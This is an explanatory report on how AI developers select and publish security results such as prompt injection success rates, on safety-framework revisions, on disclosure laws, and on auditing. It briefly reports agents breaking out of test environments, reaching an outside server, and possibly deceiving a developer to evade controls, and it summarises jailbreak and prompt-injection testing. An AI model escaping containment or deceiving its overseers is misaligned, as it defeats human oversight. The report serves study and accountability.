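| Useful work | On the same 60 tasks without attacks, it completed 58 with safeguards off and 55 with them on |
| Grader | A program; a person checked every success and 100 failures and found one error |
| Filters | Caught 460 of 500 harmful requests (92%); wrongly blocked 30 of 10,000 legitimate ones (0.3%), but 24 of the 1,000 from security professionals (2.4%) |
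| Monitoring | Covers 97% of app conversations, 80% of API traffic and all internal tests; found 43 of 50 planted cases |
| Response | 14 reports in six months: 11 fixed, 3 open. Median time to fix 9 days, counting the open cases; oldest open case 71 days |
| Weaker safeguards | 212 organisations have the cyber filters off; 38 applicants refused, 3 approvals withdrawn |
| Weights | 41 employees have access. Outside testers failed to copy the weights in 30 days but found two serious weaknesses, both now fixed. Helpful-only copies have the same protection |
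| Incidents | H-2026-004: in an internal test, an agent reached a real outside server. Staff noticed after two days. Risk rating raised from "very low" to "low" on December 1 |
| Set before testing | More than 9 broken scenarios out of 60 with safeguards on would have delayed the release |
| Not tested | Browser use, tasks longer than an hour, groups of agents |
| Who tested | An outside firm, paid by the developer, ran the injection tests; the developer ran the rest |

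## How do developers choose which numbers to publish?

The developer of the invented Heron 3 could fill in every row of its entry truthfully and still mislead customers, because it would also have decided what each row covered. Developers make these decisions in roughly this order:

1. Which tests to run. A developer that never tests its model in a browser has no bad browser result to report.
2. Which version of the model to test, and with which safeguards. A high reasoning setting or a strict filter can give a better score than most customers will get.
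3. How many attempts to give the attacker. The same model looks much safer after one attempt than after 100.
4. Which other models to include. A comparison with last year's model is usually kinder than one with this year's best competitor.
5. Which results to print, and whether to put them in the summary or on page 76.
6. When to publish. Customers may use a model for weeks before they can read about its weaknesses.
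7. What to drop from the next report. If an old test disappears, nobody outside can see whether the score got worse.

Developers have a lot of discretion over which numbers to publish. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published 24 attack success rates from its adaptive prompt injection tests, ranging from 0% to 32.5%. They cover three surfaces, with and without extended thinking, with and without safeguards, per attempt and per scenario. Anthropic was right to publish all 24, but a headline has room for only one, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* used the 0% result.

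### How true numbers can mislead

A developer conceals a result if it withholds the result because it knows that publishing it would change readers' minds. Ordinary selection doesn't require that intent. One team picks the test that ran most smoothly, another cuts a confusing table, and someone in marketing chooses the clearest chart. If each of them slightly prefers good news, the report can be far too favourable even though every number in it is true. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer concealed results or selected them in this ordinary way.

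Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 5%, and the developer runs five test suites of 100 independent attacks each. The chance that a particular suite shows two successes or fewer is:

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98 ≈ 0.118

The three terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two successes. The chance that at least one of the five suites shows a rate of 2% or less is therefore:

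1 − (1 − 0.118)^5 ≈ 0.47

A developer that runs five suites and publishes only the best result has almost an even chance of reporting 2% or less. That best result would average about 2.6%, roughly half the true rate. With ten suites, the chance of reporting 2% or less rises to 72%.

A confidence interval makes a reported success rate less misleading. For 2 successes in 100 attacks, the 95% interval is about 0.6% to 7%, which includes the true rate. But people who repeat the figure tend to leave out the interval.

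Stating all the tests in advance removes the effect. If the developer announces that it will run five suites, publish all of them and use the combined rate as its headline, it can expect about 25 successful attacks out of 500, and the chance of a combined rate of 2% or less is below one in 1,000. If it instead names a single suite in advance, the chance of a rate that low stays at 12%. That chance comes from the test's small size, and it doesn't rise because the developer can't switch suites after seeing the results.

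The calculation assumes that all five suites measure the same thing. Real suites often cover different surfaces with different true rates, so choosing the best one can mislead readers much more than the calculation suggests. For example, Claude Mythos 5 was far easier to hijack in the browser than in coding, and little of that gap was due to chance.

### Late and missing reports

A developer can postpone a safety report by labeling a release experimental. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on March 25, 2025. On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, explained that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into production. By then Google had opened the model to all of its free users, so the label did not mean that access was limited.

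Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission apparently broke promises to the US government as well as the Seoul pledge. The card that followed was six pages long, and Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI adviser, called its safety information "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later.

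The campaign group PauseAI says Google published the model's first safety report almost a month after the model's public release. According to its timeline, Google added a mention of external testers on April 28 but didn't name them. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI is an interested party, but anyone can check its dates. If Doshi was right, Google delayed publication but not testing. The delay still mattered because customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could see the results.

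SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers that publish results also often do so after launch. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the researchers did not count a flagship model's results toward its other sizes and versions, which partly explains why so few releases had results. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and count versions differently.

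A developer can say that it tests its models without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests. That statement includes no results for any release, so a customer can't use it to judge a particular model.

Some results are missing for unremarkable reasons. Anthropic left Mythos 5 and Fable 5 out of the live prompt injection contest in its Claude Sonnet 5 card because it had withdrawn both models after a US export control directive. Footnotes explain this omission and the lack of contest results in the Opus 5 card. The missing Opus 5 results still matter because contestants can change their approach when an attack fails.

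### What changed between two cards

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and its card for Opus 5 eight weeks later. The table lists the main changes to the security tests.

| Subject | Opus 4.8 card | Opus 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompt injection benchmark | Agent Red Teaming (ART): 19 scenarios, tool use only, up to 100 attempts | Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI): 28 scenarios, coding, desktop and tool use, up to 15 attempts |
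| Live contest | 12 scenarios | Not ready at launch |
| Browser attacks | 129 scenarios, with and without the safeguards then in use | 129 scenarios, without safeguards and with auto mode |
| Malicious coding requests | Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% | Opus 4.8 refused 89.42% after "evaluation updates" |
| Influence campaigns | Share of 70 criteria met, three runs per setting | Median score out of 32, eight runs per difficulty level |
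| Hacking skill | Included CyberGym | No CyberGym; CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym added |
| Attacks on the cyber safeguards | No section | In-house and outside tests |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Separate section with three kinds of test | No separate section |

Anthropic handled the change of prompt injection benchmark from ART to IPI fairly well. In the Sonnet 5 card, published between the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, it announced that it would retire ART and reported results from both benchmarks. It also re-scored Opus 4.8 on IPI, so readers can compare that model with Opus 5. Opus 5 has no ART score, however, so the older series of results doesn't extend to it.

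Anthropic said it made the change because its models had nearly reached the best possible score on ART, which left little to distinguish one from the next. The scores for Opus 4.8 partly support this. In May, Anthropic reported that when its models used extended thinking, attackers had a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.0% against Opus 4.7. In a test of 19 scenarios, that difference is less than one scenario. IPI also covers more surfaces, and Anthropic built it with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers, so the company didn't choose the new test alone.

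The change still removed some information. Readers no longer see results after 100 attempts on the public benchmark, and every IPI result uses extended thinking, whereas Anthropic ran ART with and without it. On ART, the 100-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 was 9.6% with extended thinking and 14.4% without it.

The browser test changed less visibly. The results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in both cards, so Anthropic probably used the same attacks each time. In May, it explained that red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and might therefore have missed weaknesses specific to other models. In July, it omitted this warning and placed the results under a heading about adaptive attackers. Someone who reads only the July card could easily conclude that the red-teamers had adapted their attacks to Opus 5.

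The safeguards in the browser test also changed. With the May safeguards and extended thinking on, attackers broke 3.9% of the scenarios for Opus 4.8, or about five of 129. In the July card, with auto mode, they broke one. Anthropic says it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration, which is reasonable. But a reader who compares the two cards might credit the model with an improvement that came from stronger safeguards.

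The coding refusals are harder to explain. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious requests, about the same as the revised figure for Opus 4.8 (89.42%) but six points below the May figure (95.24%). Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to updates to the evaluation, but the scores for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are identical to two decimal places in the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cards. Anthropic may have re-run only Opus 4.8, the natural comparison for Opus 5, and copied the other scores. If so, the table mixes results from two versions of the test. Anthropic could clarify this by stating which models it re-ran.

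### Silent changes to safety frameworks

Developers can also change the promises people judge their results against. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without clearly saying so.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy the developers had published to explain a revision. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the developer had to disclose. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

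Four of the pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes:

- 140 (36%) were announced.
- 134 (34%) were partly announced. The developer might say, for example, that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, without saying which ones.
- 118 (30%) were silent.

The "silent revision rate" is therefore 30% if a partial announcement counts as disclosure and 64% if it doesn't. In one case, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access, but later made this discretionary. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned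 the change.

Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to about 48% of all material changes, so the study doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. More worryingly, developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the stricter standard, they made 70% of the weakening changes silently, compared with 52% of the strengthening changes, and the difference went the same way in seven of the eight pairs.

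The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu used language models to check the coding, and no other person coded the documents independently. Two of the models' codes often differed from the final codes on whether a change was fully or partly announced, but matched them 94% of the time on whether the developer had mentioned it at all. All the models were versions of Claude, whose developer was one of the companies under study. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the documents. They fall to 20% and 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

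Zhu doesn't claim that developers hid changes on purpose. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they added than what they loosened. Publishing a complete list of changes would be the remedy in either case.

Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes failed the stricter standard. It has logged much smaller changes elsewhere. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it recorded changing "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in the description of an earlier commitment. The added word narrows the promise, but Anthropic explained in the log that it restores the original wording, a claim readers can check.

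### Good reasons to withhold

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends maximum transparency by default but advises withholding test data with dangerous content, details of attacks that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in later models' training data and spoil the test.

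The department calls this practice "selective disclosure" and approves of it, but its reasons mostly concern the design of a test rather than the score. A developer can keep every attack secret and still publish how many worked, how it built the test and how it checked the results. Occasionally a score is sensitive too, because it could direct attackers to an unfixed weakness. In that case the developer can give the result to a government body and publish it after fixing the weakness.

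Anthropic gave its reasons for withholding information when it asked Mythos 5 to review part of the Opus 5 card. It didn't want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it couldn't yet support. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a training method or the workings of a filter, but a weaker one to withhold an attack success rate, because a competitor can learn very little from it about how to build anything.

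Testing also costs money. Running Anthropic's coding test on Opus 5 with and without extended thinking, and with and without safeguards, takes 32,000 attempts for that one surface. A small developer can't do this for every release, and even a large one has to choose which tests to run. Cost is a valid reason for not running a test, but not for withholding the result of a test the developer has run.

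Developers may also fear that honesty will count against them. In May, Anthropic stated in its summary that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it worked as an agent. Anthropic also published unusually detailed browser results. Yet the headline of VentureBeat's comparison was about Anthropic's 31% hijacking rate, not the developers that had published less. A manager at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such a figure.

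### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will disclose even unflattering facts because buyers would otherwise assume something worse.

Suppose developers' attack success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. A customer who sees no figure might assume the average, 20%, so every developer with a lower rate gains by publishing it. The remaining developers then have rates between 20% and 40%, so the customer assumes 30%, and those below 30% publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and the customer can take a missing figure to mean a 40% rate.

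The argument requires every developer to know its own rate and customers to know that it does. Here they often don't. Suppose that half of the developers have never run the test, and that their true rates are spread in the same way. Let *t* be the rate that customers assume when they see no figure. Developers that have run the test stay silent if their rate is above *t*, and customers' assumption is correct on average if *t* equals the average rate of all silent developers:

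t = [0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (40 − t)/40 × (40 + t)/2] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − t)/40]

In the solution, customers assume a rate of about 23.4% for a developer that stays silent, only slightly worse than the overall average. A developer that has measured a rate of 39% can benefit from this assumption by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish that developer from ones that never ran the test. About 41% of the developers that know their rate would stay silent.

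The other conditions are also weak in practice:

- Publishing must cost nothing. If it does as much harm to a developer as a five-point worse reputation, through bad headlines for example, developers with rates above 30% stay silent.
- Customers must be able to trust the published figure. A developer with a true rate of 5% can publish its luckiest suite and report 2%, so pressure to publish may produce more flattering numbers instead of more honest ones.
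- Customers must notice what is missing. Few buyers have a list of the results that a complete report would contain.
- Everyone must agree on the measure. When companies use different attacks and attempt budgets, a developer can usually find some test on which it looks good.

Readers therefore shouldn't assume the worst whenever a figure is missing. When more than 96% of a group of releases have no safety results, as in the SemiAnalysis count, a missing result is weak evidence about any one model. It is stronger evidence if the developer published the same result for its previous model, or mentions a test but gives no score. In those cases the developer can clearly run the test, and customers should ask for the result.

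### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for reports to label each standard test "published", "run but withheld" or "not tested", with a reason for either of the last two. Readers could then distinguish developers that have no result from those that are withholding one. In the example above, the developer with a 39% rate would have to publish it, admit that it had a result, or lie about it. These labels would take almost no effort to add, and Anthropic's footnotes about its live contest already serve the same purpose.

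A developer that expects a bad result could skip the test and truthfully write "not tested". To prevent this, every major release should include results from a small set of core tests, run with a fixed limit on attempts and with safeguards both on and off. The same table should include the previous model's results, so that readers can see whether security has improved.

Core tests become less useful as developers train their models to pass them. ISED recommends keeping a large share of test data private and suggests that impartial outside bodies hold it. When the tests eventually need replacing, developers should run the old and new versions on the same models for at least one release, as Anthropic did with ART and IPI, and repeat any warnings that still apply.

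Preregistration, which means recording a test plan before seeing the results, would prevent developers from choosing among test suites based on those results. The plan must specify the model version, safeguards, attempt budget and unit of measurement, because "We will test browser security" would fit any of Anthropic's eight browser results for Opus 5. A developer that wants to keep the plan secret until launch could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

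Preregistration works less well for AI models than for drug trials, because developers test many snapshots during training. By the time they write the plan for the final model, they may already know which tests it will pass. Developers should register the plan before training ends and report how many earlier snapshots they ran the same tests on. They will sometimes have a good reason to depart from the plan, such as a broken test, and can explain it in the report.

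Zhu proposes that developers who revise a commitment list every material change and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. The same rule would suit system cards. Readers had to compare two documents of about 200 pages each to learn that Anthropic had changed the safeguards in its browser test. A one-page table of tests added, dropped and altered since the last card would have made that comparison unnecessary.

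## What does the law require developers to publish?

California and the European Union now restrict some of these choices for the largest developers, and New York will join them on January 1, 2027. Under all three sets of rules, a developer must assess certain risks and report what it did, but it chooses the tests. None requires a particular security metric, such as the attack success rate after a set number of attempts. China sets pass marks for some services, but they cover harmful content rather than attacks, and the public doesn't see the results.

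### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with affiliated companies, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

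Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including all of this information in a system card.

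The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. A developer could plausibly argue that it had complied by writing, "We assessed the model under our framework and it crossed none of our thresholds. One outside firm took part. We took no other steps." In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but under the operative section, developers are only "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice.

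The subject matter is narrow too. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A leak of a company's correspondence by a hijacked email assistant would almost never qualify. A cyberattack that a criminal plans and directs using a jailbroken model apparently wouldn't qualify either, because a human is in charge. Much of the security testing reported in current system cards therefore goes beyond what California requires.

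The rule on when to publish is stricter. Deployment means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. For a model above the computing threshold, calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably wouldn't justify a late report today.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing of safeguards and protection of unreleased weights. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This should make the silent revisions that Zhu measured harder, although a developer could give a general justification that doesn't list every change.

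A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This description is better than an unexplained gap, but the redaction rules have a limited effect on security results. The law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out an awkward figure without redacting it.

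The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An invented test result would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a developer breaks it by running five test suites and publishing only the most flattering set of results, since every number in the report would be true.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach".

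### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models and requires providers of the most advanced ones to address risks such as weapons development, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements by other means.

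Signatories send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The report also contains evaluation results, samples of test inputs and outputs, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the safeguards and their limitations.

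The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results and protections at a high level, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken its safeguards. Companies that build products on a model have a separate right to technical documentation, normally within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

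The Code requires safeguards against jailbreaks to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, but it doesn't specify how many attempts an attacker gets or the maximum success rate allowed. A developer also states which kinds of attacker, including insiders, it intends to protect the model weights from, and explains how its measures do that. Two companies could both comply after testing against attackers of very different skill.

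The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deliberately omits numerical targets (key performance indicators) and says not to expect them in the final version. It strengthens the reporting commitments instead.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

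The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

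On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke out of test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

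ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the new questions were needed because the Commission still lacked a full picture. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't reveal incidents that the developer has missed.

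Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible later step, so the word "investigating" in some headlines overstates how far the case had gone. The Commission may face a legal challenge if it goes further. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

### Which incidents count?

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the threshold for such an incident is high. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't count unless it did catastrophic damage or the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that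 materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition is broader and includes incidents that cause no deaths. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Neither system gives the public a prompt account of incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. It also exempts the summaries that large developers file, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information, which could show how common serious incidents are but not whose models caused them.

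### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's but did not add a security metric.

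New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures with the state and report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

Unlike California, New York has a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, with the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that power covers the content of safety reports, the office could require specific figures without a new law. Illinois will require similar reports from 2028, along with independent audits.

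There is no equivalent federal statute. President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, that discourages states from regulating AI, and a federal law could override SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) disagrees, partly because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Congress may take up the question again, since the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, helped by voters' concerns about AI.

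### China

China's binding rules mainly govern services offered to the public. Providers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but the rules don't require developers to publish a risk report for each model. This may be one reason SemiAnalysis found so few Chinese releases with safety results.

Unlike the Western laws, this process has numerical pass marks, which China's cybersecurity standards committee set in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

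Pairing the two refusal rates is sensible, but the tests use direct questions, so they don't measure how well a model resists a determined attacker. Grok 4.5 refused about 96% of FAR.AI's direct harmful requests, just above China's pass mark for refusals, yet FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for it. FAR.AI's questions were different from China's, so the 96% figure doesn't mean Grok would pass the Chinese test.

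### The rules side by side

| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | China (public AI services) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or confidential | Public report and framework; confidential summaries on internal use | Full report confidential; public summary where necessary | Published framework; disclosures filed with the state | Assessment goes to the authorities |
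| Timing | Before or at release | Before the model goes on the market | Before or at release | Before the service opens |
| Content prescribed | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Detailed headings on risks, evaluations, safeguards and security | Close to California's | Content tests with pass marks |
| Particular security metric | None | None | None in the statute | None for adaptive attacks |
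| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 or 5 days for the most urgent kinds | 72 hours | General cybersecurity rules |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

### Should the law name the metrics?

Tests become outdated much faster than laws. If a 2025 law had required results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Anthropic would still have to run it, even though its models now score close to the maximum. Developers would also have a strong reason to train their models for whichever test the law named.

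*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues more broadly for flexibility. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. If companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, lawmakers can learn from it, provided that officials can check it. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from people close to the system they describe. Ziosi helped to lead the drafting of the EU Code, and two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

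The drawback of flexibility is that developers keep most of the choices described in the previous section. Companies that report different tests also give lawmakers poor evidence for writing better rules, which weakens the main argument for leaving the choice open.

A law that specified how developers report results, instead of which tests they run, would still make sense after the current benchmarks fell out of use. For each security result, it could require developers to publish the previous model's score on the same test and the details needed to interpret the result, such as the sample size and the number of attempts allowed. A regulator could also keep a short list of core tests and replace it every year.

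California has no such mechanism. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

### Have the reports changed?

There is little direct evidence so far of the laws' effects. In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues) compared companies' existing commitments and practices with the Code's third draft. This provides a baseline from before the laws took effect, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study since. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53.

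Some system cards have clearly improved. Anthropic's September 2026 card separates the model's hacking skill from the strength of its safeguards, which the company's early 2025 reports did not do. The law may have contributed little to this improvement, because Anthropic's models had also become much more dangerous and researchers had criticised the earlier reports. The California legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily.

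Any effect of SB 53 should be easiest to see among developers that used to publish safety reports late or not at all. Researchers could count how many major releases had a report on launch day before and after the law took effect in January 2026, and compare developers the law covers with those it doesn't. They should separately count the reports that include security results, because a developer can meet the deadline with a report that has none.

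## Who checks the numbers, and how?

A law can require a developer to publish a security figure without ensuring that the figure is correct. Outsiders check developers' figures in four main ways, which differ in what the checker can see, who pays and who decides what the public learns.

| Kind of check | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing commissioned by the developer | Often the model before release, with or without safeguards | Usually the developer | The developer, in its own card | Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 5 |
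| Testing by a government institute | Early access under a voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within the terms of the agreement | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 |
| Independent testing through public access | The same service that customers use | The tester or its donors | The tester | FAR.AI's leaderboard |
| Audit of the developer's own evidence | Internal documents, data and staff | Varies; METR takes no payment | The auditor, but the developer can redact | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |

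Commissioned testers can run tests that no other outsider could, such as attacking an unreleased model with its filters switched off. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such tests as a way to validate the company's safety claims and find its blind spots. But readers usually see only what the developer publishes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often omit how outside testers worked and sometimes don't name them.

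Government institutes have skilled staff and funding independent of the developer, but they rely on its cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute, AISI, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

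These institutes can also find weaknesses that a quick test would miss. CAISI, the American institute, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team later combined them with a prompt injection, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

A tester who uses the public service doesn't need the developer's approval to publish, so FAR.AI could report hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's and xAI's models. But such testers can't switch safeguards off, examine internal versions or see which tests the developer ran. They may also worry about losing their accounts or facing legal action. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect researchers who work in good faith.

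Only an audit of a developer's evidence can show how the developer arrived at its claims. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Auditing one figure

METR reviews broad judgements about risk, but an auditor could also check a single security figure. The developer of the invented email assistant Heron 3 reported that attackers broke 5 of 60 scenarios (8%) with safeguards on, after 100 attempts in each. An audit of that figure would have six steps, shown below with invented findings.

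1. Confirm that the developer tested the product customers use. The auditor compares the model version, filters, instructions and reasoning setting in the test records with those on the live service. Sending both versions the same few hundred prompts would show whether their replies follow the same statistical pattern. This step catches tests of an early snapshot or of a stricter filter than customers get, but not changes made after the audit.

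2. Obtain the full list of tests. Records of computing jobs are better than a list from staff, who may forget or omit a run. Suppose the records show four more sets of 60 scenarios, in which attackers broke 9, 10, 11 and 12. The combined rate is then 47 in 300, or 16%, almost twice the published rate. This step catches selective reporting, unless the developer ran tests on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

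3. Inspect the logs. Suppose they show 66 scenarios, six of which the developer dropped because of technical faults, and that attacks had already succeeded in three of those six. Including them gives 8 of 66, or 12%. The logs can also reveal miscounted attempts and attacks that never reached the model. They can't reveal much if someone has altered them.

4. Re-grade a sample. An auditor can easily read every recorded success, but missed successes are harder to find among about 6,000 attempts. If the auditor reads 300 random failures and finds no mistakes, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of 1%, or about 60 attempts. That is enough to change the result in all 55 scenarios recorded as unbroken. The auditor should therefore also read the most suspicious attempts in each of those scenarios. This step catches grader errors and definitions of success that are too narrow.

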